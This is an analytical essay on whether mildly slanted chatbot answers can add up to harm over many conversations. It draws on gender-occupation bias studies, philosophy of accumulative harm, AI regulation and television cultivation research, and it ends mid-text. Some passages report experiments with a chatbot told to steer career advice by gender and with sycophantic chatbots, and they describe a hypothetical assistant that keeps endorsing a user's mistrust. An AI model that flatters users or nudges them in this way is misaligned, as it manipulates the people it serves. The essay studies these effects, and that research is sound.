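# Cumulative low-level exposure as a harm model for evaluating conversational AI

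## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The cumulative-exposure model is the hypothesis that a chatbot's answers can each be acceptable and still harm its users if they lean mildly in the same direction over hundreds of conversations. For example, an assistant might call nurses "she" and engineers "he" slightly more often than the facts warrant. A person could use it every day for a year without reading a sentence that was false or even odd, because most nurses are women and a nurse in a story usually gets one pronoun or the other.

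According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women were 87.3% of registered nurses and 21.8% of civil engineers in the United States in 2025. An assistant that matched those figures would make about one nurse in eight a man and about one civil engineer in five a woman. Suppose it instead makes one nurse in twenty a man and one civil engineer in ten a woman. A user who reads about one nurse and one civil engineer a day would then encounter about 18 male nurses in a year instead of 46, and about 37 female civil engineers instead of 80.

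A slant is a consistent lean of this sort, in wording, emphasis or assumptions that would seem acceptable in any single answer. The worry is that by December this person will believe more firmly than in January that nursing is for women and engineering is for men, and will act on that belief when a daughter asks what to study.

### Why the question arises for chatbots

Researchers asked a similar question about television long ago. It is pressing again partly because people use chatbots so much. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that by mid-2025, more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. That is roughly 25 messages a week per user, or 1,300 a year. OpenAI has since reported more than a billion weekly users, a milestone that Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*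 dates to August 2026.

One language model also serves very many of these people at once. If a slant changed the career choice of one user in ten thousand, it would affect 100,000 people among a billion users. But this argument relies on the number of people reached, and would hold even if effects never built up in anyone. The cumulative-exposure model also requires effects to grow within a single person.

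Some systems also store details from earlier sessions, where a session is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and a chatbot. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list memory, personalisation and people's readiness to treat chatbots as human among the reasons to expect larger risks than from earlier technologies. They are concerned about persuasion spread thinly over many sessions, which is harder to detect than manipulation within one. For example, a stored note that a user's daughter is "good with people" could skew career suggestions months later. Memory can equally carry a correction into later sessions.

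### The argument in five premises

The hypothesis is easier to test as an argument with separate steps:

1. Each answer is acceptable by itself.
2. The answers lean the same way.
3. They reach the user often.
4. Their effects last long enough to add up.
5. The sum is a harm.

The conclusion is that passing tests of single answers does not show that sustained use is safe. A single-answer test, also called a single-turn benchmark, sends a model one prompt and scores the reply. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, likewise warn against declaring a system safe for long use because a sample of its outputs contained no unacceptable response. *Position* (2026), a paper on building language models for users' well-being, similarly claims that single-session evaluation tends to miss "repeated small nudges".

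The five premises bear on two conclusions. To show that some slant harms people in this way, all five have to be true of it. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole set about 17%. The conclusion about testing requires only that a chatbot could pass every single-answer test while the premises held. But no test excludes every remote possibility, so this second conclusion matters in practice only if the premises are plausible for slants that real chatbots have. The premises therefore need to be checked one at a time.

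### The basic tools

A stereotype is a belief that ties a trait or role to a social group. It can be partly true. Most nurses are women, for example, but someone who puts the share at 95% overstates it by about eight percentage points. Framing is the choice of which side of the same facts to present. "Seven nurses in eight are women" and "one nurse in eight is a man" give the same statistic but may leave a reader with different pictures of the job, so a description can be slanted without being false.

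To learn whether a chatbot changes people, researchers prefer a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. Some wrote alone, some used a chatbot with neutral instructions, and some used a chatbot told to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. The students who wrote alone were the control group, which shows what happens without the treatment. They chose a job that matched the gender stereotype in 45.0% of essays, compared with 71.4% for students using the biased chatbot and 39.0% for those using the neutral one.

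Students were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should differ in little except their assistant, and the 26-point gap between 71 and 45 is an estimate of the biased assistant's effect. Without a control group, a reader might attribute all 71 to that assistant. But the experiment is a poor test of cumulative low-level exposure, because each student wrote one essay in one sitting and the bias was strong. When the biased chatbot wrote essays by itself, it gave 93.5% of the women a typically female job. The students' essays also don't show what they believe, since they may simply have accepted the assistant's suggestions.

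Studies measure beliefs on different scales, so researchers often convert differences into a common unit. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, and an SD effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. Suppose a questionnaire scores how strongly people associate nursing with women from 0 to 100, with an SD of 20. If users of a slanted assistant average 62 and the control group averages 60, the effect is 2/20, or 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user of the slanted assistant would be at about the 54th percentile of the control group, a difference too small for anyone to notice in conversation.

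Every such estimate is uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeats of the study. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open language model OLMo 3 write short life stories about workers, then scored how favourably each story portrayed the worker's social standing. In the earliest version of the model, stories about women scored 0.20 SD higher than stories about men, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.33. That range excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A null result is good evidence that an effect is small only when the interval around it is narrow. For the general positivity of the stories, the difference was 0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.20, which is compatible with no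 difference but also with one of nearly 0.2 SD.

Precise estimates need large samples. A simple two-group trial needs about 770 people in each group to estimate an effect to within 0.1 SD either way, and about 77,000 to estimate it to within 0.01. If one sentence about a nurse moves a reader by 0.01 SD, a trial of that sentence alone is very unlikely to detect the effect, so researchers have to look for the combined effect of many such sentences.

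A correlation describes how closely two measures go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly 2,986 social categories, many of them occupations, were associated with men or women in Google Images and in news text. The correlation between the two measures was 0.5, so either one accounts for about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in the other. A correlation doesn't show what caused what. Li and colleagues point out that a person who grows more isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of it, may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both.

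### What would count for and against each premise

Acceptability is the simplest premise to check. Researchers can show reviewers unlabeled single answers from a slanted assistant and a neutral one, and see whether both pass at the same rate. If the reviewers catch the slanted answers, an ordinary single-answer test can too, and evaluators don't need the cumulative-exposure model for that slant.

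To test whether the answers lean the same way, we have to count many of them and compare the result with a benchmark. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.5 million fictional worker profiles from four language models across 41 US occupations, each from a fresh request. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 gave the same gender to 99% of profiles and Gemini 2.5 to 89%. This lean is much stronger than "slightly", at least when someone asks for a profile.

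The direction is less settled. Van der Linden and colleagues found that models reversed the real gender majority in 27 of 164 pairings of an occupation with a model, and 20 of those reversals made women the majority in male-dominated jobs. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the workforce data. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports results closer to the running example, with nearly all of 22 models overusing "she" for typically female jobs and favouring "he" for typically male ones. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), by contrast, the median share of male characters across occupations was below 20% for all ten models tested, compared with 47% in labour statistics. Gadhia and colleagues likewise found that OLMo 3 assumed a person was a woman more often than the workforce share, except in the most heavily male occupations. The versions from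 later training stages all had higher odds of assuming a woman than the earliest version did.

So the running example looks about right for nurses, but whether it holds for engineers depends on the model and the task. This variation matters because slants in opposite directions partly cancel for anyone who uses several products. It also means that researchers have to measure the dose, the strength of the slant in each exposure, for the system and task at issue rather than infer it from a general reputation for bias.

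A slant has no effect until someone reads it. Delivered exposure is the number of slanted answers a person actually receives, and the evidence for it has to come from records of real conversations. The average user's 1,300 messages a year cover cooking, code and everything else. If one in a hundred mentions a nurse or an engineer, the average user gets 13 exposures a year, not 365. Finding few relevant answers in the logs would be strong evidence against the premise for this slant, while finding many would support it. A slant in tone may reach users far more often than a slant about two occupations, because it can affect answers on any subject.

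The effects also have to last. The unit effect is the change that one exposure causes in a person, and retention is the share of that change that remains when the next exposure arrives. If every exposure adds the same unit effect *u* and retention is always *r*, the total rises towards a ceiling of *u*/(1 − *r*). With a unit effect of 0.01 SD and retention of 50%, the total never exceeds 0.02 SD, even after a lifetime of daily exposure. With retention of 99%, the ceiling is 1 SD, and the total reaches 0.97 SD after a year of daily exposure. The same small unit effect can therefore add up to a negligible or very large total, depending on how fast it fades.

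Real people may not follow that formula. They may show habituation, a weakening response as the same stimulus repeats, so that later exposures add less than early ones. Evidence for the premise would be accumulation, meaning an effect that grows with the number of exposures beyond what one exposure produces. A trial could give some people one slanted answer and others a hundred, and measure both groups again after a delay. If the second group ends up no further from the control group than the first, and the confidence intervals are narrow enough to detect a difference, the premise fails for that slant.

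Even a lasting change is not necessarily a harm, since people ask for advice in order to change their minds. Li and colleagues insist that a study must specify an adverse outcome and then examine its link to AI use. In the nurse and engineer case, that outcome could be a false estimate of how many nurses are men, which researchers can check against workforce figures, or, more seriously, worse career advice to a son or daughter. The choice of outcome can determine whether a study finds harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week experiment with chatbots that tended to agree with their users. People who talked to these chatbots became less satisfied with their real-world social contacts. Their emotional well-being was no different from that of people who talked to neutral or challenging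 chatbots, so a study that measured only well-being would have found no harm.

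## When acceptable answers add up to a harm

Deciding which changes in a user count as harms requires a definition of harm. The best-known one comes from the philosophy of criminal law. John Stuart Mill held that a society may restrict people's freedom against their will only to prevent harm to others. In *Harm to Others*, Joel Feinberg (1984) worked out what "harm" must mean for that principle to guide legislators.

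### Feinberg's definition

Lin (2006) explains in *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law* that Feinberg defines a harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. An interest is more than a desire. Lin remarks that people care passionately about football teams and desserts, but that calling every disappointment over them a harm would trivialise the concept. Feinberg also excluded passing unpleasantness, such as a grating noise or a badly performed play, unless it is intense or prolonged enough to set back a person's interests.

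By this standard, a user who comes to believe that 95% of nurses are women, when the figure is 87%, has hardly been harmed. But if the user then talks their son out of nursing, the son may have been harmed.

Feinberg called harms with many small causes "accumulative harms". Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, defines an accumulative harm as a harm to some person that many people's actions bring about, when no single person's action is sufficient to cause it. For example, exhaust from many cars can make someone ill, even though no single car emits enough to do so.

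To apply this to a chatbot, we replace people's actions with answers. An accumulative harm is then a setback to someone's interests that many answers cause together but none would have caused alone. This definition leaves open whether each answer does a little harm or none. It excludes the case where one terrible answer in five hundred did the damage, because a reviewer could have found that answer. The substitution also changes who is responsible. Thousands of drivers can each say that their car made no difference, but all five hundred answers may have come from a single company's product.

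The requirement that a harm be "wrongful" is hard to apply to chatbots. Feinberg saw nothing inherently wrong in driving a car or refining copper, so he considered pollution wrongful when it broke a regulator's rules for allocating permits. Calling a nurse "she" isn't inherently wrong either, and no regulator has comparable rules for it. Lin drops the requirement outside criminal law. A brickyard that obeys every regulation and long predates the houses around it still harms its neighbours with noise and dust. Researchers studying chatbots can also drop the requirement and ask whether users are worse off without deciding whether anyone is at fault.

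The idea of harm from repeated small acts also has a history in the study of racism. The psychiatrist Chester Pierce coined the term "microaggression" in 1970, and *Microaggressions as Violence* (2020) quotes his view that each offence may be "relatively innocuous" while the cumulative effect on the victim is enormous. Pierce was describing slights that harm their target directly, but a slant about nurses can do harm indirectly, as when a parent reads the answers and then advises a child, which makes the harm harder to trace.

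### Many torturers, many victims

A serious harm could consist of steps that nobody can notice. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tested this idea by imagining a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In what he called the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns the switch on his own victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but is in severe pain after all thousand. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every instrument. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit called these people the Harmless Torturers, and thought each of them was acting as wrongly as ever.

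Parfit uses a case about thirst to answer the objection that a pain hasn't got worse if nobody can notice the change. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and a thousand wounded men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose the cart already holds 100 pints and no man would notice another thousandth. If an unnoticeable change could not relieve thirst, each man's thirst would be at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. A whole pint would then relieve a man's thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, which is false.

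That conclusion is absurd, so some step in the reasoning must be wrong. Parfit rejected the assumption that unnoticeable changes make no difference, since people can mind a pain slightly less without being aware of it. Anyone who keeps the assumption must instead deny that the comparisons are transitive, and so accept that acts can together make a pain much worse even if none of them makes it worse individually. On either view, the fact that nobody could notice an act's effect does not excuse it. A reviewer who sees no difference between the effects of one slanted answer and one neutral answer has therefore learned little about the effects of five hundred slanted answers.

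Parfit added a case that divides people more. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would produce. The torturer presses the button once. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but many people he knew disagreed on the grounds that the tiny effect is not part of a larger set of effects that people produce together.

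This excuse doesn't work for a company whose assistant slightly overuses "she" for nurses, even though films and relatives have done the same for decades. Films and relatives aren't natural causes, so the company is one contributor among many, like a Harmless Torturer on an ordinary working day.

### One person turning the dial

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents a version of the problem with only one person, who wears a device that passes electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same, but the highest is unbearable. Once a week the wearer may move the dial up one notch in return for $10,000, but can never move it down. Each week the offer looks excellent, yet someone who always accepts it ends up in agony and would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

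Quinn thought the self-torturer should pick an acceptable stopping point and keep to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains why this sensible advice conflicts with the usual theory of rational choice, under which it is irrational to pass up something you would prefer, all things considered. Wherever the self-torturer stops, one more notch and another $10,000 would be preferable. Each step is therefore rational under the theory, even though the steps lead to a result that the self-torturer regards as terrible. Similarly, when a safety policy evaluates answers one at a time, every answer can be acceptable even though together they cause harm.

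White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, calls the puzzle an especially clear example of a common predicament, in which repeating an act has significant bad effects even though the effects of each act are insubstantial. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies it to people and governments that put off action on climate change. Quinn himself wrote of the self-torturer that "most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013).

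Quinn's case fits an individual chatbot user, who alone takes every step and bears the total harm, and who gets a real benefit from each step, in this case a useful answer. The Harmless Torturers fits a population in which many products each slightly affect a very large number of people. The Bad Old Days, in which one torturer works on one victim, describes the individual user's case from the company's side.

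Unlike the self-torturer in Quinn's story, who can try the higher settings beforehand and learn how bad they are, a user can't try out the beliefs they will hold after a year with an assistant. The user therefore has no good way to choose a stopping point, and someone else would have to measure the total.

Quinn's dial also never slips back, so retention is 100% and a thousand notches add up to a thousand units of current. If the current fell by half each week, the self-torturer would never get above the equivalent of setting 2, and could collect $10,000 a week for life in comfort. Parfit's switches likewise stay turned. Both philosophers stipulated that the steps add up, but researchers have to find out whether they do for chatbots. The stories show that harmless steps don't guarantee a harmless total, but they are not evidence that any real total is large.

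### Accumulative AI risk and "trajectory neglect"

Li and colleagues define accumulative AI risk as "risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback of user–AI interactions". This is wider than Feinberg's idea because it includes order. Exhaust fumes do much the same damage whatever order the cars drive past in, but order can matter with an assistant. A request may become more persuasive once the user trusts the source, and details a user disclosed for separate tasks may reveal much more when combined. A later answer can also correct an earlier one.

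The definition also covers sequences in which some answers are plainly bad. The cumulative-exposure model is the narrower case in which every answer is acceptable and the harm comes from repetition.

Li and colleagues illustrate the risk with a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and keep endorsing the same account, until alternatives become harder to consider. They offer this as a scenario to investigate and don't claim it happens with every system.

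Their "trajectory neglect" thesis is that safety work underestimates harms of this kind because it gives priority to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They have three reasons for expecting this:

- Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, but a gradual loss of willingness to consider other views leaves no comparable record.
- Users bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to a conversation, so it is hard to attribute a change to the assistant.
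- A test of outputs usually has a clear target and a repeatable scoring procedure, while a study of people requires choices about the outcome, the duration and the baseline.

The thesis doesn't rank accumulative harms above catastrophes or treat them as equally severe, and it doesn't establish that they are occurring. The three reasons explain why a slow harm could go unnoticed, but there would also be no incidents if the pattern of use harmed nobody.

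Li and colleagues also warn that a change in a user is not in itself evidence of harm, since a good assistant may make someone more confident or less lonely. They cite research in which people used AI companions over a week and felt less lonely just after using them. A study that treated every change as harm would wrongly include this one.

Feinberg's test helps researchers identify the interest that a change has set back. People will still disagree about whether some changes, such as a growing attachment to an AI companion, are losses, so Li and colleagues want the standard of harm to be as open to scrutiny as the data.

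### Three places where something can build up

*Lecture II* (2024), on justice in online communication, describes a person trapped in a tank who will drown if the water exceeds 700 litres. Many people each add some water, and no single contribution makes the difference, but the water collects in the tank and the person drowns. Online, the platform plays the tank's role by combining separate, perhaps harmless messages into a pattern. With chatbots, three different things could play that role, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

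The effect may build up in the system. A model's context is the text it processes when it writes a reply, including the conversation so far, and memory carries stored details into later sessions. A mistaken assumption about a user can persist in either and make later answers more slanted. Li and colleagues distinguish both from a change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they don't assume that every assistant learns new parameters from each conversation. In this case the dose grows, but the user's beliefs may not have changed, and clearing the context and memory should remove the extra slant.

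The harm may instead build up in the user's beliefs, habits or feelings. The cumulative-exposure model requires this kind of growth, in which the slant in the answers can stay constant while its effect increases. Clearing the assistant's memory would not undo the change in the user, and some of it should remain for a while after the user switches to a neutral assistant.

The harm may also build up across a population. If a million people each read only one slanted answer, fewer women might apply for engineering courses. *Beyond the Individual*, a paper on governing AI's harms to society, observes that a practice often becomes harmful to society through its "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" (quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). It adds that people find it hard to feel responsible for a harm that arises only from their actions combined with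 everyone else's.

A trial in which each participant reads a single answer can support a claim about harm across a population, but not a claim that harm builds up in one person with repeated exposure.

Parfit imagined a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus, and so delays either a hundred others by twenty seconds each or a thousand others by two. Both add up to 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. It is debatable whether that is as bad as making one person 33 minutes late, a question that doesn't arise when small effects add up within one person. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) argues that we should not always simply sum the harms to individuals, weighted by their probability.

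Parfit's example doesn't depend on the answer, because if most commuters drive for the same reason, everyone loses a lot of time every day. Each driver delays many people slightly, and the delays from all the drivers add up for each person. Slants from several products could add up in one user in the same way, if they lean in the same direction.

### The debate over small effects

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how much a small effect matters. Robert Abelson's *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985) used an example from baseball in which the average batter gets a hit in 27% of attempts and the standard deviation between batters is 2.5 percentage points. A good batter, one standard deviation above average, gets a hit in 29.5% of attempts, and a weak batter, one standard deviation below, gets a hit in 24.5%.

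To find how much skill explains, we divide the variance (the square of the SD) due to skill by the total variance. For a single attempt this is 0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73), so skill accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in whether the attempt succeeds, and the rest is chance. Over 500 attempts, the good batter gets about 25 more hits than the weak one. Most of the luck averages out, so skill accounts for about 61% of the variation between batters' records.

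In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), David Funder and Daniel Ozer proposed that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining single events but can have consequences in the fairly short run, as the events multiply. In *Small Effects* (2022), Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Jason Rentfrow compared psychology with genetics, where many genes each contribute slightly to a trait, and concluded that small effects are normal in studies of complex behaviour. They argued that these effects become meaningful at scale and over time.

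Two groups replied in 2023. Maximilian Primbs, Charlotte Pennington and colleagues rejected the comparison with genetics and objected that the argument could be used to call any small effect important. They wanted empirical evidence, or at least a falsifiable line of reasoning. In *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, Farid Anvari, Rogier Kievit and colleagues asked researchers to consider the processes that would counteract an effect in ordinary life as well as those that would amplify it.

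Abelson's example supports their caution. A hit in April still counts in September, but a small change in someone's belief may not last. The batter's skill also stays constant all season, so repeated at-bats reveal how batters already differ, which is not the same as an effect growing within a person.

In the earlier example, a daily answer moves a user by 0.01 SD. Multiplying by 365 gives 3.65 SD after a year, which would put the average user beyond more than 99.9% of the control group. A few pronouns seem unlikely to have so large an effect, so something, such as fading between exposures, must counteract the buildup.

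The critics are right, then, that claims about a single person need evidence that the effects accumulate. Götz and colleagues have a stronger argument about scale, because slight effects on a million people add up even if each one fades before the person's next exposure. Whether the total matters depends on what those people do as a result.

### A small shift across a fixed threshold

Suppose interest in engineering follows a bell curve among a million girls, and a girl applies for an engineering course if her interest is at least 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above the average. About 66,800 apply. Now suppose a year of slanted answers lowers every girl's interest by 0.1 SD. The cut-off is then 1.6 SD above the new average, and about 54,800 apply. A shift too small to notice in any one girl has reduced applications by about 12,000, or 18%. Even a shift of 0.01 SD would reduce them by about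 1,300.

The result depends on where the cut-off lies. A cut-off near the average affects the most people, while one far above it produces the largest proportional change:

| Cut-off, in SD above the original average | Applicants before | Applicants after a 0.1 SD shift | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 460,200 | −39,800 (−8%) |
| 1.5 | 66,800 | 54,800 | −12,000 (−18%) |
| 3 | 1,350 | 970 | −380 (−28%) |

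The result in this example depends heavily on some of its assumptions. The cut-off has to stay fixed. If a university instead admits its 50,000 highest scorers, lowering every score by the same amount changes nobody's place. The scores must also still be lower on the day the girls decide, so a shift that fades within a week matters only if it comes just before the deadline. And if the slant mainly affects girls who were never close to applying, few decisions will change.

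Not all of the 12,000 missing applications are harms, since some of these girls may be happier in medicine. Others will have lost a career that would have suited them, but nobody could identify which girls they are. *Lecture II* calls this kind of harm stochastic, meaning that an act raises the probability that someone will suffer it without making clear who. It uses "collective harm" only for many small contributions that add up to something serious in one person's experience, which is closer to the cumulative-exposure model.

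A threshold also makes imperceptible steps less puzzling. Pain can increase gradually from mild to severe, but a girl either applies or doesn't. For any girl who crosses the threshold, some last small push made the difference, even if nobody could have noticed it.

### How the law treats harm that builds up

Legislators have begun to recognise harms of this kind, but only in limited circumstances. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would have banned certain manipulative systems if they were likely to harm an individual. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) objected that "harm can accumulate without a single event tripping a threshold of seriousness", which makes such harm hard to prove. The paper contrasted the draft with the law on intimate partner violence, which increasingly considers the dynamics of a relationship rather than one-off events.

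The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does mention such harm. Recital 29 supports prohibiting systems that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, "including harms that may be accumulated over time". But a recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duty of its own. The binding prohibitions on such systems are in Article 5. They cover only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

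The recital thus supports reading "significant harm" to include harm that accumulates over time. But an assistant that calls engineers "he" slightly too often would probably still fall outside the ban, because it does not use manipulative techniques or exploit anyone's vulnerability.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires many online services to protect children from harmful content, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, issues guidance on how to comply. Ofcom uses "cumulative harm" for the harm that results when a child repeatedly encounters harmful content, or encounters a harmful combination of content. A combination can include material that isn't harmful alone but increases the risk from something that is. For instance, ordinary dieting tips might make posts that promote an eating disorder more dangerous. But at least some of the content has to be of a harmful kind, so the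 definition wouldn't cover a year of acceptable answers about nurses and engineers.

Pollution law offers a model for cases where each answer is acceptable but the answers together cause harm. Kernohan argued that leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from accumulative harms to the public, and that pollution rules should instead aim to prevent harm to people's interests. A comparable rule for chatbots could limit how far a thousand answers about engineers, taken together, may differ from the workforce figures, without faulting any single answer. To set that limit, a regulator would need to know how much harm a given difference causes.

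## Cultivation through long exposure to television

Television is the best-studied case of a steady slant that reaches people for years. George Gerbner, a communications researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began studying it in the late 1960s for a national commission on violence. He theorised that people who watch a lot of television come to see the real world as more like the world on the screen. He called this process cultivation and attributed it to patterns that recur across cartoons, comedies and police dramas, rather than to any single programme. The theory is an early version of the cumulative-exposure model, and researchers have been testing it for five decades.

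### Counting, asking and comparing

Gerbner's method starts by counting what appears on television, a step called message system analysis. In *Trends in network television drama*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) describe videotaping a week of network drama each year and having two pairs of trained coders code each programme separately. The coders noted every act of clear physical violence and every major character who committed or suffered it. Slapstick and scripted accidents counted too, because viewers can learn from them who tends to get hurt.

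The team measured agreement between coders on a scale where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they agreed perfectly. In the 1969–1976 samples, agreement was 0.93 on a character's sex but only 0.69 on whether the character was good or bad. Evaluators of chatbots should likewise expect to agree less about a slant in tone than about the number of pronouns.

Next, the researchers write a question that would get different answers based on television and on real-world statistics. In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters were involved in violence as attackers, victims or both. For the real world, Gerbner and colleagues cited a rate of 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. They asked adults whether their own chance of being involved in violence in any given week was about one in ten, which the researchers treated as the television answer, or about one in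 a hundred.

Both options are far too high if violence means recorded crime, because an annual rate of 0.32 per 100 is about one in 16,000 per week. The question can therefore show which way people's errors lean, but not whether they know the true rate.

Finally, the researchers compare people who watch little television, typically an hour a day or less, with people who watch four hours or more. The cultivation differential is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. In a 1979 national survey, 84% of both light and heavy viewers with low incomes gave the television answer, so their differential was zero. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers and close to 84% of heavy viewers gave it, so the differential was somewhat under 22 points.

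### Mainstreaming and resonance

Gerbner and colleagues called this pattern mainstreaming, meaning that heavy viewing narrows differences in outlook between groups. Another example uses the Mean World Index, which measures mistrust with three questions, such as whether most people would take advantage of you if they got the chance. Gerbner and four co-authors give figures from American surveys of the 1980s in their chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). Among people who had not been to college, 53% of both light and heavy viewers gave at least two mistrustful answers. Among people with some college education, the figure was 28% for light viewers and 43% for heavy viewers. The gap between the two groups was therefore 25 points for light viewers but only 10 for heavy viewers.

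Resonance is the idea that television has more effect on people whose own lives match its message. In the 1979 survey, heavy viewers over 55 were 13 points more likely than light viewers of that age to believe, wrongly, that the elderly are the most likely victims of violent crime. Among people under 30, heavy viewers were 3 points less likely to believe it.

Together, mainstreaming and resonance can explain almost any result. Mainstreaming predicts little or no differential in a group that already gives the television answer, and allows a negative one in a group with extreme views. Resonance predicts an especially large differential where television matches people's experience. Gerbner and colleagues attributed the zero differential among poorer people to mainstreaming. But among poorer people in cities they found an unusually high correlation, 0.26, between viewing and a set of fearful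 answers, which they attributed to resonance. Both explanations may be right, but the results can't test the theory if researchers choose the explanation after seeing them. Researchers studying chatbot users should therefore state in advance which groups they expect to change and in which direction.

### Facts, attitudes and what comes easily to mind

Researchers distinguish first-order effects, which are changes in people's estimates of facts such as the crime rate, from second-order effects, which are changes in attitudes such as mistrust. Either can occur without the other. Men outnumbered women on American television by three to one in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the chapter in Bryant and Zillmann, heavy viewers did not conclude that society had fewer women than men, a belief everyday experience contradicts, but in most groups they scored higher than light viewers on a scale of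 sexist attitudes.

*Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas and the Cultivation of Fear* found a similar split in data from 1972 to 2010. Changes in the amount of violence on popular shows predicted changes in Americans' fear of crime, but not in how much crime they thought there was. So a study that only measures chatbot users' estimates of what share of nurses are men could miss a change in what they think men ought to do.

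The leading explanation for first-order effects, from L. J. Shrum, is based on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A heavy viewer has seen thousands of fictional assaults. When asked about crime in a survey, the viewer quickly recalls some of them, doesn't stop to discount them as fiction, and takes the ease of recall as a sign that assaults are common. In *Processes and Effects in the Construction of Social Reality*, people who watched more television gave higher estimates and answered faster, as this account predicts.

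Answering speed is indirect evidence, though, and the experimental support is mixed. *Media Priming and Accessibility* lists a 2010 experiment by Karyn Riddle among the studies that support the account. Riddle varied how often, how recently and how vividly 213 students saw violence on television, but this had little effect on their reaction times.

If people construct estimates on the spot from whatever they remember, as Shrum proposes, repeated exposure may only keep certain examples easy to recall, without forming a firm belief. Their estimates could then drift back once the exposure stops.

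### How large the effect is

In a 1997 meta-analysis, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, who both wrote with Gerbner, pooled two decades of cultivation research. They found an average correlation of 0.09 between how much television people watched and how closely their beliefs matched its portrayal of the world. In 2021, they and Erik Hermann estimated the correlation at 0.107 from 3,842 effect sizes in 406 independent samples. The average had held steady for decades, even though television had changed greatly.

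In a 2022 analysis of attitudes to gender roles, covering 57,542 people in 69 samples, the same three researchers found an average correlation of 0.102, with no sign of decline over nearly fifty years. The correlation was weaker for attitudes about work and public life, which a slant about nurses and engineers would most directly affect. For social media, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found an average of 0.123 from 460 effect sizes in 66 samples.

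These averages may be somewhat too high. In the 2021 analysis, smaller samples produced larger correlations, as would happen if small studies with weak results tended to stay unpublished. The 2022 analysis included only published papers. Averaging also can't remove an error that most of the studies share, such as not accounting for why some people watch more.

A correlation of 0.1 means that viewing accounts for 1% of the variation in a belief. Suppose half of a population watches heavily and half holds the belief. Then 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers hold it. If the belief is measured as a score on a scale, heavy viewers average about 0.2 standard deviations higher than light viewers. Knowing how much someone watches is therefore almost useless for guessing that person's belief.

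When critics objected that these effects were small, Gerbner and his co-authors replied that margins of 5 to 15 points can decide an election. They also argued that comparing heavy and light viewers understates television's influence, since light viewers still watch some television and live among people who watch more. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show whether it misses any influence, or how much.

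We also can't learn much about accumulation from the correlation. Suppose heavy viewing causes a lasting difference of 0.2 SD. To maintain that difference, the extra viewing has to add only 0.002 SD a day if daily retention is 99%, but 0.1 SD a day if it is 50%. A week after giving up television, someone would still have 93% of the effect in the first case and less than 1% in the second. Researchers who surveyed each person only once would find the same correlation in both cases.

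### Whether television causes the difference

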